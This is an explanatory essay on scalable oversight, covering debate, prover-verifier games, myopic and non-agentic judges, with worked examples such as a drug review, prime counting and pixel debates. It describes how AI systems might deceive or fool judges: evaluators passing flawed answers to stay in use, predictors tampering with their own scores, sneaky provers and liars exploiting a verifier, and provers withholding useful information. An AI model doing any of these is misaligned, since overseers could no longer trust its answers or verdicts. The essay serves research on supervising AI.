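# Keeping the judge simple by moving search onto competing debaters or provers

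## Judging open-ended work without searching

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems on work too large or too difficult for them to check alone. In two families of proposals, debate and prover-verifier games, powerful AI systems find the evidence and errors, often in competition with one another, and a weaker judge, human or machine, rules on what they present. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate in its present form. Prover-verifier games draw on the older theory of interactive proofs in computer science.

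Suppose an AI system writes a 40-page review of the evidence on a drug, and a judge must decide whether a hospital can rely on it. Every citation is real and every figure matches its source. But the review omits one trial in which patients on the drug did worse than patients on a placebo. The judge can't discover this by rereading the review, so somebody has to search a trial registry.

Language models struggle to spot omissions even when they have the original text to compare against. *AbsenceBench* (Fu et al., 2025) gave models a document and a copy with passages removed, and asked what was missing. The models of that year did poorly, and the task was harder when fewer passages were removed. Results improved substantially when a placeholder marked each gap. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, reports a similar weakness in model judges.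 When a panel checked candidate errors, it confirmed 32.2% of the wrong doses and 24.6% of the fabrications, but only 6.1% of the omissions. Placeholders can't help a judge find omissions, because inserting them requires knowing where the gaps are. An automated search for a better judging prompt instead settled on having the judge list what a note should contain and then check for each item. For the drug review, that list would have to include every trial of the drug, which the judge can't learn from the review itself.

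*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls this the closed-world limit. It represents an ordinary model judge as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work, C is any accompanying material, such as a scoring guide or references, and ŷ is the verdict. If the deciding fact is not in x, C or the judge's own memory, the judge cannot find it by reading more closely. The survey's examples include checking a dosage against current prescribing information and checking a scientific claim against the papers it cites. A judge's memory may include a famous trial, but probably not one published last month.

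### How agentic is a judge?

Search here means choosing, step by step, what to look at or try next to find evidence, flaws or better answers. For example, a reader who notices that an investigator ran a sister trial and then looks for it is searching. A judge is more of an agent if it chooses what to examine next, acts on the world over several steps, or is trained with rewards for anything beyond the present verdict.

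A classifier that reads a finished transcript makes no choices and only outputs the probability that one side is right. If its training scores each verdict separately against a known answer, nothing that happens after a verdict affects that verdict's score. A judge who can question the two sides does choose what to examine, and the questions change what the sides go on to say, but the judge's actions affect only the conversation. A judge with a browser has far more to choose from and can affect things outside the conversation. It sends requests to servers, may run code, and could send email from a logged-in account.

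Developers can choose a judge's reward separately from its tools. They could train the browsing judge only on the accuracy of each verdict. They could also unintentionally give a bare classifier a stake in later events by keeping whichever version led to happier customers a month after release. The questioning judge falls in between. To teach it to ask good questions, training has to pass credit back from the verdict to the questions that led to it, so the judge learns to plan within a case even if nothing after the verdict affects its reward.

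You et al. describe an agentic judge as a loop. At step t the judge takes an action a_t according to a policy π and its current state s_t, receives an observation o_t, and updates its state. After T steps it computes a verdict from s_T. Their definition is looser than the three questions because it also covers a fixed script that always runs the same checks in the same order. Such a script gathers evidence, but its programmer made all the choices beforehand.

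### Weak, simple, non-agentic, trustworthy

Discussions of modest judges often conflate four properties. A weak judge is less capable than the systems it judges. A simple judge reaches its verdicts in a way that a person can inspect and understand. A non-agentic judge maps its input to a verdict without choosing its own investigations or acting on the world. A trustworthy judge is right often enough to rely on, even when someone tries to fool it.

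A proof checker has all four, which may be why they look like one thing. In November 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which algebraic expressions can't be computed efficiently. Anthropic's proof passed three independently built checking programs, according to the Czech news site Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). A checker only confirms that each line follows by the rules, which takes no mathematical ideas.

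In other cases, these properties do not always occur together. Irving and colleagues built a small image classifier that named a handwritten digit after seeing six of its pixels. It was weak and non-agentic, but it was right only 59.4% of the time with random pixels, so nobody should have trusted it alone. A twenty-line program that bids in online auctions is simple but agentic. A medical student is weaker than a professor of pharmacology, but with a free afternoon and access to a registry, the student may find the missing trial when the professor, reading only the review, does not.

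A non-agentic system need not be weak, either. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in it. One intended use is as a guardrail that vets the actions of other AI systems, which they say requires it to be at least as cognitively capable as the system it guards. They also describe how a system that does no searching can acquire a preference. A classifier trained with the standard log-likelihood objective favours no outcome, but it acquires a preference if its designers give one class twice the weight of another.

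### Why some researchers want evaluators without goals

An evaluator with goals can use its verdicts to pursue them. It might pass a flawed answer because approving answers keeps it in use, or because the answer's author will return the favour. Alignment researchers have therefore looked for ways to train a system to be indifferent to everything after its current answer, a property they call myopia. A myopic judge's training rewards only its current verdict, not the verdict's later effects.

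In *Partial Agency* (2019), Abram Demski gave an early account of why ordinary predictive training might have this result. Suppose a predictor learns from one case at a time, and a slightly worse answer on Monday's case would make Tuesday's case much easier. Monday's update penalises the worse answer. Tuesday's update strengthens whichever parts of the network produced Tuesday's good answer, which may not be the parts that did the manipulating. The manipulative habit is therefore penalised in full but only partly reinforced, so it tends to weaken over many updates. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the rewards its actions earn, lacks this protection because it can credit earlier moves for later success. Demski called these ideas very rough intuitions. In the comments, Wei Dai suggested that a capable predictor might leave tomorrow's cases alone and tamper with today's score,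 for instance by overwriting the memory that holds it.

In *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger discuss how myopia relates to deception. A deceptive system gives up reward now for more reward later, so a system that doesn't care about later reward should have no reason to deceive. In their test case, pressing a button gives a reward of 1 in this episode and a penalty of 10 in the next, so a myopic agent should press it. But suppose the penalty falls on every agent after step 1,000, and the agent does not know which step it is at. Once it puts more than a 10% chance on being past step 1,000, its expected loss exceeds 1 and it does not press the button, even though it cares only about its own present reward. A perfectly myopic agent can also have a bad goal, and Xu and Hubinger warn that training a system on one step at a time does not guarantee that it will think one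 step at a time.

Bengio and colleagues describe three pillars of agency: intelligence, affordances (the scope a system has to act) and goal-directedness. They think the gravest risks of losing control require all three. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and limits the affordances to computing probabilities. A follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), makes the training condition stricter. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, no reward depends on the effects of its deployed answers, and developers may not choose between versions based on their effects after release.

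The 2026 paper proves that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those at any one level of training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. The inequality is easy to establish, but it is useful only if both numbers are small. The paper argues that they are, because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers and nothing in training rewards the coordination. These arguments seem reasonable, but they have not been tested on a working system, since the paper specifies the preparation of the data only as a list of requirements. An "honest" predictor here is one that reports what its data support, so it can still be wrong when the data are limited.

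The trouble with open-ended work is that data are thin. If the hospital asks such a predictor whether the drug review omits an unfavourable trial, it might return 30%. Even if that figure were perfectly calibrated for reviews of this kind, the hospital would still not know which trial to read. Bengio and colleagues accept that some tasks need agency and put it outside the predictor, in scaffolding, which is explicit, auditable code that calls the predictor and may use other tools. Their 2025 paper had already described how this can go wrong. A user can build an agent around the non-agentic predictor by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, carrying out each answer and feeding back the results.

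*Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* describes a change of mind on the same point. Gillen had expected language models to stay useful and free of goals all the way up to doing research, but came to think that research ability requires some goal-directedness. This is one researcher's judgement, with no experiment behind it, but the missing trial offers it a little support, because whoever tracks the trial down must keep pursuing it after repeated failed searches.

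### Giving the search to somebody else

Debate and related methods aim to move the necessary searching from the judge to the competing AI systems. One system defends the review, and another earns a reward for defeating that defence, so it has a reason to search the registries. If it finds the missing trial, it shows the judge the registry entry and the results. The judge can then confirm in a few minutes that the trial tested this drug and went badly, and that the review never cites it.

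The scheme relies on checking an answer being easier than finding one. Wedding seating is an everyday example. Given a hundred guests and a list of pairs who must not share a table, anyone can check a finished plan in minutes, but finding one may mean working through an enormous number of arrangements. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, formalises this difference with two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input, such as n² or n³. NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, like the finished seating plan, that a computer can check within such a bound. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody had proved it by early December 2026. The VP ≠ VNP result concerns an algebraic analogue and does not settle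 the question. In supervision, Irving and colleagues compare P to tasks people can demonstrate themselves, and NP to tasks where people can only recognise good results. They aim debate at a harder kind of task, where a flaw may be too subtle for the judge to notice until somebody points it out.

The drug review belongs there. The claim that it omits an unfavourable trial has a short certificate, the trial itself, but the review's author can't attach a certificate showing that it omits nothing important. The judge can only infer this from a capable opponent's failure to find an omission despite having every incentive to find one. The strength of that inference depends on how well the opponent searched. The exhibits must also be genuine. Irving and colleagues compare debate without genuine exhibits to debating whether a coin landed heads when nobody ever reveals the coin.

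Three arrangements recur in the research. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, and each earns reward for winning. In consultancy, the usual baseline, one system argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong, and nobody opposes it. In a prover-verifier game, a prover supplies an argument or proof and a verifier decides whether to accept it. There may be no opponent, and the verifier may itself be learning.

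Theorists evaluate all such arrangements by two guarantees, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest party with a correct claim can get it accepted. Soundness means that the judge rejects a false claim whatever strategy its defender uses. Many formal definitions require both only with high probability. Both are needed because a judge could achieve completeness alone by accepting every claim, or soundness alone by rejecting every claim.

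For the seating plan, the judge can get both guarantees without help, because a good plan passes and a plan that puts two enemies at the same table fails, however well someone argues for it. For the drug review, both guarantees depend on how the contest goes. Completeness requires that someone who wrote a thorough review can defend it against an opponent who cites a trial of a different dose. Soundness requires an opponent who finds the missing trial and is willing to present it.

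## How debate reduces a large argument to one line a judge can check

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two debaters, Alice and Bob, see the same question and each state an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge's instructions can be as loose as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

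Neither debater has to defend a wrong answer. If Alice has already given the right answer, Bob can give it too and try to support it better. In training, one model plays both sides and learns from its wins and losses. This method, called self-play, is how DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go and chess. After training, a user can take the model's opening answer without running a debate. People can judge some of the training debates, then train another model to predict their verdicts and judge the rest. Irving and colleagues argue that this model judge can be less capable than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

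The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. If the claim holds, each debater's best strategy should be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible and look for details the other missed. Training debaters in a setting where the claim fails would produce skilled liars.

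### One path through the tree

In one example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. From that word alone, the judge can't tell whether there is somewhere better. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them resigns, doubting that another statement would change the judge's mind.

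The judge's confidence is not a reliable sign that the debate should stop. After hearing "Bali", the judge may have felt sure of it because they had forgotten about passports. After the passport objection, they may then have felt sure of Alaska because they didn't know about the expedited service.

A debate about where to travel leaves out many relevant facts, such as that Bali has nicer beaches, Alaska is pleasant in summer, it is currently February, and Hawaii is both warm and inside the United States. The full argument for the right answer is a tree in which each destination branches into objections and each objection into replies. If every statement had ten possible replies, a debate of six statements could go a million ways, and the judge would read only one of them.

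A single path can still be evidence about the whole tree because each debater picked the branch most favourable to their side at each of their turns. If there were a better objection to Alaska than suggesting Bali, Bob should have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching Go. The best opening move depends on every possible continuation, and a novice can't evaluate any of them. But the novice can watch two strong players finish one game and count the score, which gives some evidence about the opening.

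To keep the debate on one path, the game needs rules that would seem odd in conversation. If Alice proposes Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, she should lose, even if Hawaii is the best choice, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving any point unanswered. Human judges may find this hard to apply. Suppose Bob makes one moving argument and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one is misleading. The judge should rule against Bob, even though Alice hasn't refuted the moving argument.

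This rule is too harsh on arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, such as the drug review, which pools small trials. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They think experiments are needed to find out whether people can judge such debates.

### From P to PSPACE

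Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program, H, to estimate how much a debate can add to what a judge can do alone. H runs in polynomial time and outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. The debaters may be arbitrarily powerful. In the formulas below, q is the question, ∃x means "there is a statement x such that", and ∀y means "for every statement y".

| Statements | The answer is yes if | Class | Similar training method |
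|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) = 1 | P | supervised learning from labelled examples |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP | reinforcement learning on the judge's ratings |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P | two-round games |
| n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1 | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| polynomially many | the same pattern, growing with the length of q | PSPACE | games of variable length |

If the debate has no statements, the judge answers alone. With one statement, Alice supplies something like the finished seating plan and the judge checks it. With two, Alice wins only if the judge would side with her whatever Bob replied, so the formula gains a "for every". The drug review needs at least two statements, because its author claims that there is a review x such that, for every omitted trial y a critic might produce, the judge will still find the review sound. A third statement would let the author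 reply that the omitted trial tested a different dose.

The classes with a fixed number of statements make up the polynomial hierarchy. PSPACE contains all of them. It is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long the computation takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. Complexity theorists generally believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though they haven't proved it. The judge, H, is a polynomial-time program in every row of the table, so it doesn't become more powerful as the debates get longer.

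Irving and colleagues prove that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many statements gives the right answer. Their proof is two sentences long because a textbook theorem already turns every PSPACE problem into a formula that alternates between "there is" and "for every". That theorem relies on a halving argument, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues sketch in a footnote of *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026).

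Take a computer whose entire state, including its memory, fits in m bits, where m is polynomial in the length of the question. It has at most 2ᵐ possible states, so if it ever reaches "yes", it does so within 2ᵐ steps. Alice claims that it reaches "yes". The judge can't rerun the computation, because that many steps might take too long, so Alice writes down the computer's state at the halfway point. Bob picks the half he says is wrong, and Alice then gives the state halfway through that half. After m rounds, they disagree about only a single step, which the judge checks against the computer's rules.

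If Alice's claim is true, she can give the true halfway state every time, and the last step will pass. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever halfway state she gives, so Bob can always choose a false half, and the last step will fail. Alice and Bob make only polynomially many statements, each of polynomial length, so the judge can follow them all.

Conversely, a computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins any such debate by trying the possible statements one at a time and storing only the line it is currently exploring. This may take exponential time, which PSPACE allows. Debate with a polynomial-time judge therefore solves exactly the problems in PSPACE, a result usually written DEBATE = PSPACE.

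### Catching a false count of primes

Irving and colleagues apply the same idea to counting prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice claims 26. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to 26. Since the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too. Bob names a wrong one, and Alice has to split that range in turn. One possible game goes like this:

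| Halving | Alice's claim | How she splits it | The half Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 in 1–100 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 (really 10) |
| 2 | 11 in 51–100 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 76–100 (really 4) |
| 3 | 5 in 76–100 | 3 in 76–88, 2 in 89–100 | 76–88 (really 2) |
| 4 | 3 in 76–88 | 1 in 76–82, 2 in 83–88 | 83–88 (really 1) |
| 5 | 2 in 83–88 | 1 in 83–85, 1 in 86–88 | 86–88 (really 0) |
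| 6 | 1 in 86–88 | 1 in 86–87, 0 in 88 | 86–87 (really 0) |
| 7 | 1 in 86–87 | 0 in 86, 1 in 87 | 87 (not prime) |

After seven halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 87 is prime. The judge divides it by 3, gets 29, and rules against her.

The judge did seven additions and tested one number. Working alone, it would have had to test all 100. It chose none of the ranges and could have done all its work from the written record after the debate. Alice chose where to hide the false prime. Bob made every decision about where to look next, so he had to know the true counts, or at least enough of them to recognise a false half each time.

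The judge now knows that 26 is wrong, but it hasn't established that the answer is 25. To establish that, someone would have to defend 25 against the same challenges. An honest Alice could do it, because she would give the true counts whichever half Bob named, and the last number would pass the test.

Suppose Bob mistakenly names 1–50 at the first halving. Alice's figure of 15 for that half is correct, so she can answer truthfully from then on and win. The judge then accepts a false total despite doing every addition and the final test correctly. Soundness therefore depends on Bob's skill, just as completeness depends on Alice's.

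The example also clarifies what it means to say that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Alice said "26" without effort, but Bob had to do a good deal of counting to refute it. Lying is "harder" only in the sense that a lie loses to an opponent who plays perfectly.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Perfect play can take a great deal of computation. In a debate over how many primes have up to n binary digits, the judge needs about n rounds and one primality test, while the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps. For 100 digits, that is about a quadrillion steps, which a large computer can manage. For 400 digits, the judge needs only about 400 rounds, but counting takes about 10⁶⁰ steps, more than any computer can perform.

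The theorem avoids this problem by giving the debaters unlimited computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that this lets the honest debater simulate exponentially many steps, and that the theorem leaves open whether liars would have an advantage if debaters had realistic limits. A liar might gain one, for example, by giving an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate.

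The theorem also does not show that training will find optimal play. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that could prevent it. Both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. Then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.

The judge in the theorem is limited but never makes mistakes. People, however, tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and they may be unable to follow a long debate even if they can check each step. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, this limit does not weaken debate. For example, the prime-counting judge needs only the current claim and its two halves. But Irving and colleagues suspect that people would make more mistakes when judging this way.

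Irving and colleagues also consider a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is a particular lemma on page 1729. Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. Alice can't keep moving her objection to earlier pages, because she committed to that lemma as the *first* mistake. The debate narrows until the judge must decide whether one sentence follows from three others, all full of unfamiliar words. A careful reader can sometimes do this, just as anyone can see that if all wugs are blickets and this is a wug, then it is a blicket. They expect the example to leave readers uneasy, and ask whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but isn't.

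Another difficulty is that the simple protocol works only for deterministic processes. Suppose Alice claims that a simulation of 1,000 fair coin tosses came up heads every time. Bob can keep halving the sequence, but he will only reach a single toss that came up heads, which is plausible. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes the theorem hold, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real debaters could learn to play the resulting game.

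Early trials with people showed that debate also assumes a debater's claims have a definite meaning. Debaters can reinterpret most sentences later, though not one like "Eleven primes between 51 and 100". In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran at OpenAI in 2019 on tricky physics questions. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a worse one. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

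Free-flowing debates didn't work reliably, even when capable judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or ask a new one to regain control of the conversation. Both sides often just rephrased the strongest part of their case. Barnes and colleagues therefore wrote rules that narrowed the debate. Each debater made an argument of two to four claims and objected to parts of the other's. The debaters then argued one disputed objection in a new round, and the result of the last round decided the whole debate.

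This made ambiguity a bigger problem. A dishonest debater held to one claim could say it had meant whatever was now most convenient. Cross-examination addressed this by letting a debater question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know which reading will later be useful, so a debater who keeps changing its meaning is likely to be caught in a contradiction. In theory, this expands the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, and Barnes and colleagues thought it also helped in practice. The group was still working on the problem of arguments too big for either debater to understand. These trials are informal, but they suggest a debate doesn't settle on one line of argument just because both sides want to win.

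### Who thinks of the subquestions?

Debate grew out of an attempt to understand iterated amplification, which *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed in the same year. In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI system, and combines their answers. The system then learns to produce the combined answer directly. This makes it slightly more capable, so the person can use copies of it to answer slightly harder questions, and the process repeats.

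A person comparing two designs for a city's public transport might ask what each would cost, how useful each would be, and what could go wrong. They might then split the question about usefulness into questions about particular routes and groups of passengers. Because human time is expensive, a model trained to imitate the person's choices does most of this work.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. Models trained this way learned almost as quickly as models trained on correct answers. The method needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to break up a question, depending on the task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked examples. But a hand-written program supplied the demonstrations, and the researchers say the results don't show whether people can break up interesting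 real-world questions.

Thinking of the right subquestion may be the hardest part. In the drug review, the useful one is whether the investigators ran another trial of the same drug, and someone who thinks to ask it has nearly found the missing trial. A person could instead ask a copy of the system to look for any problems with the review, much as one of the suggested transport questions asks it to look for risks. But if that copy reports none, basic amplification doesn't reward another copy for proving it wrong.

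Irving and colleagues compare debate with amplification by dividing amplification into three jobs. A questioner thinks of subquestions, an answerer answers them, and a checker combines the results. The answerer resembles a debater and the checker resembles the judge, but the questioner learns by imitating people, whereas a debater learns by trying to beat its opponent. Debate can therefore work even when it is "superhumanly difficult" to think of subquestions that would expose a false answer. This is an early, clear statement of the case for moving search off the judge. The judge has to recognise a good challenge, but no human has to think of one.

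In the holiday example, suppose there are 1,000 destinations and the human can compare only two at a time. Amplification needs something like a knockout tournament, about ten rounds deep, with 999 comparisons. In a debate, Alice names the best destination she can find, Bob names a better one if there is one, and the judge makes a single comparison. The debaters still have to examine the other destinations, but they do it before they speak.

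Irving and colleagues note that this advantage disappears if designers train amplification's questioner to expose inconsistencies in the answerer's answers. The questioner would then effectively be a debater.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

In 2018, language models were too weak to hold useful debates, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. The judge was the weak classifier that was unreliable on random pixels. Irving and colleagues had trained it to recognise digits from a few random non-black pixels, and they kept it fixed during the debates.

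One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing non-black pixels, up to six in total, or four in a harder version. The debater whose digit the judge scored higher won.

When the judge saw six pixels chosen at random, it identified the digit with 59.4% accuracy. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The gain comes from the choice of pixels, not from narrowing the judge's options from ten digits to two. To win on an image, the honest side had to defeat all nine possible lies, each in a separate game. If the pixels had been the same in every game, that would have been equivalent to picking the right digit out of ten.

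Irving and colleagues suggest that an image usually contains more pixels that support the truth than support any particular lie. In one of their examples, a liar arguing that a 5 is a 6 reveals the curve at the bottom, which the two digits share. The honest debater reveals pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none.

These results depended heavily on making the liar name a digit in advance. Without that rule, the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, so it could start by arguing for a 6 and then switch to an 8. The honest side's win rate then fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Committing to a claim in advance has the same purpose as the rule against switching from Alaska to Hawaii.

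The experiment also moved search from the judge to the debaters. Before each move, a debater tried out 10,000 continuations using Monte Carlo tree search, a standard technique in game-playing programs. The judge just scored the pixels it was given. The debaters scored their trial continuations with the judge's own network, so they could predict exactly how it would score anything they showed it, and the liar could exploit this. Most of the liar's successes came from passing off other digits as 8s or 9s, probably because debaters couldn't reveal black pixels, and a black pixel where an 8 should have a stroke would have exposed the lie.

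Irving and colleagues also built a website where people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything, true or false, but each could reveal only one genuine pixel per debate. If Alice says that a certain spot is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, he in effect admits that she is right. The threat of this one check can therefore discourage lying throughout the debate, often without anyone using it. In informal games at OpenAI the honest player usually won, but the researchers left formal experiments for later.

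*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) turns the pixel game into a mathematical model. In the model, the world consists of many separate features, and the debaters take turns revealing them to a judge that updates perfectly on what it sees. The model leaves out lies about individual features, because a debater gains nothing from a lie that its opponent can point out and the judge can test and punish. If each debater has N turns and the answer depends on at most N features, the true answer wins, because either debater can reveal every relevant feature on its own.

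If the debaters have fewer turns than there are relevant features, the result can be very wrong. Suppose ten switches are each equally likely to be on or off, and the question is whether the number switched on is odd. Each debater may reveal nine switches. The honest debater reveals nine, and its opponent spends its turns on irrelevant facts. The tenth switch stays hidden, so the judge's probability that the number is odd is exactly 50%, the same as before the debate.

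The prime-counting game avoids this limit because Alice has to give subtotals and Bob can challenge whichever is false. The judge checks only one fact, even though the total depends on 100 separate facts. Under the same rule, four halvings would settle the ten switches. A debate about 100 drug trials could be just as short if the debaters could summarise groups of trials in claims the judge knows how to combine.

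## Prover-verifier games, where the verifier is trained too

In the pixel game, the judge stayed the same while the debaters searched for ways to convince it. In a prover-verifier game, both sides are trained: the prover learns to write arguments that the verifier will accept, and the verifier learns which arguments to accept. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, hoping that a reliable method of checking would emerge from this contest without anyone having to design it.

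The game concerns yes-or-no questions. The prover sends one message about the question, and the verifier then outputs v, the probability that the answer is yes. The prover's loss is −log v whatever the true answer is, so it always argues for yes. The verifier's loss is −log v if the true answer is yes and −log(1 − v) if it is no. The players therefore have the same loss when the answer is yes and opposing losses when it is no.

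### Who commits first

Suppose half of all weddings have a seating plan that keeps all enemies apart, and the verifier must judge whether a particular wedding does. The verifier can't find a plan but can check one. The prover either sends the best plan it can find or always sends a blank page. The verifier either checks what it receives or ignores it and always answers 50%. The table shows each player's average loss, using base-2 logarithms (lower is better). It adapts an example from Anil and colleagues' proofs, but caps the verifier's confidence at 99% to keep every loss finite.

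| | Prover sends its best plan | Prover sends a blank page |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier checks | verifier 0.01, prover 3.3 | verifier 3.3, prover 6.6 |
| Verifier ignores the message | verifier 1, prover 1 | verifier 1, prover 1 |

Suppose the verifier commits first. If it commits to checking, the prover does best by sending real plans, because its loss is then 3.3 instead of 6.6. The verifier's loss is 0.01, compared with 1 if it ignored messages, so it commits to checking. The prover then shows a good plan whenever one exists, and sending a bad plan doesn't help it.

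If the prover commits first, it instead chooses to say nothing useful. If it commits to sending real plans, the verifier will check them, and the prover's loss will be 3.3. If it commits to blank pages, the verifier can do no better than answer 50%, and the prover's loss will be only 1. The verifier's average probability of yes is 50% in both cases, but the logarithm penalises one near-certain rejection more than two answers of 50%. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can't tell what is true.

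If the players choose at the same time, training could settle into either of two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither player can improve on by changing its own strategy alone. In one, the prover sends plans and the verifier checks them, and in the other, the prover sends blank pages and the verifier ignores them.

Anil and colleagues also varied when the players learn which question they face. A verifier that knows the question before choosing its strategy can adopt "always answer yes" or "always answer no", whichever is right, and it never learns to check anything. Of the eight orders of play they compared, only two have equilibria that coincide exactly with complete and sound ways of checking, and in both the verifier commits to a strategy first, before it knows the question. The proof assumes that a complete and sound way of checking exists within the verifier's abilities. The game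 may help the verifier find it, but can't create one if none exists.

One experiment used small images that each contained one plus sign, either red or blue. The prover always argued that the plus was blue. The verifier could see only part of the image, so it needed the prover's message to know where to look. The prover learned to send the location of the blue plus or, if there wasn't one, of the most convincing patch. The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. The verifier still rejected every false claim, while another verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim under the same attack. The successful result came from the best of four training runs, at the point where that run performed best, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

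### Helpful and sneaky provers

At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Their prover wrote worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and their verifier estimated whether each was correct. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

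They wanted to fix a problem with ordinary training. When they rewarded a model only for correct final answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Their alternative was a loop:

1. The prover writes many solutions to problems with known answers. Some are wrong.
2. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
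3. The researchers freeze the verifier and train the prover by reinforcement learning. A prompt tells the prover to be either helpful or "sneaky". The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones.
4. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, both models return to their starting weights, and the loop repeats.

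Freezing the verifier in step 3 approximates the order of play in which the verifier commits first.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI's summary of the study, includes a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the third round, the sneaky prover multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, making Shawna 15 and her father 75. The rest of the solution follows correctly from that error. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover generally needed more training to fool the verifier.

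To see whether people could check the solutions too, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on less heavily optimised ones. With the helpful prover, the contractors' accuracy and speed improved from round to round, until its solutions were as easy to check as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The game made the model better at mathematics and preserved the clarity of its solutions, but it didn't make them clearer than they were at the start.

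The helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as a prover trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively.

The improvement carried over from a small model to people, even though nobody had trained the provers on human judgements of clarity. There is weaker evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch. It comes from a pilot in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

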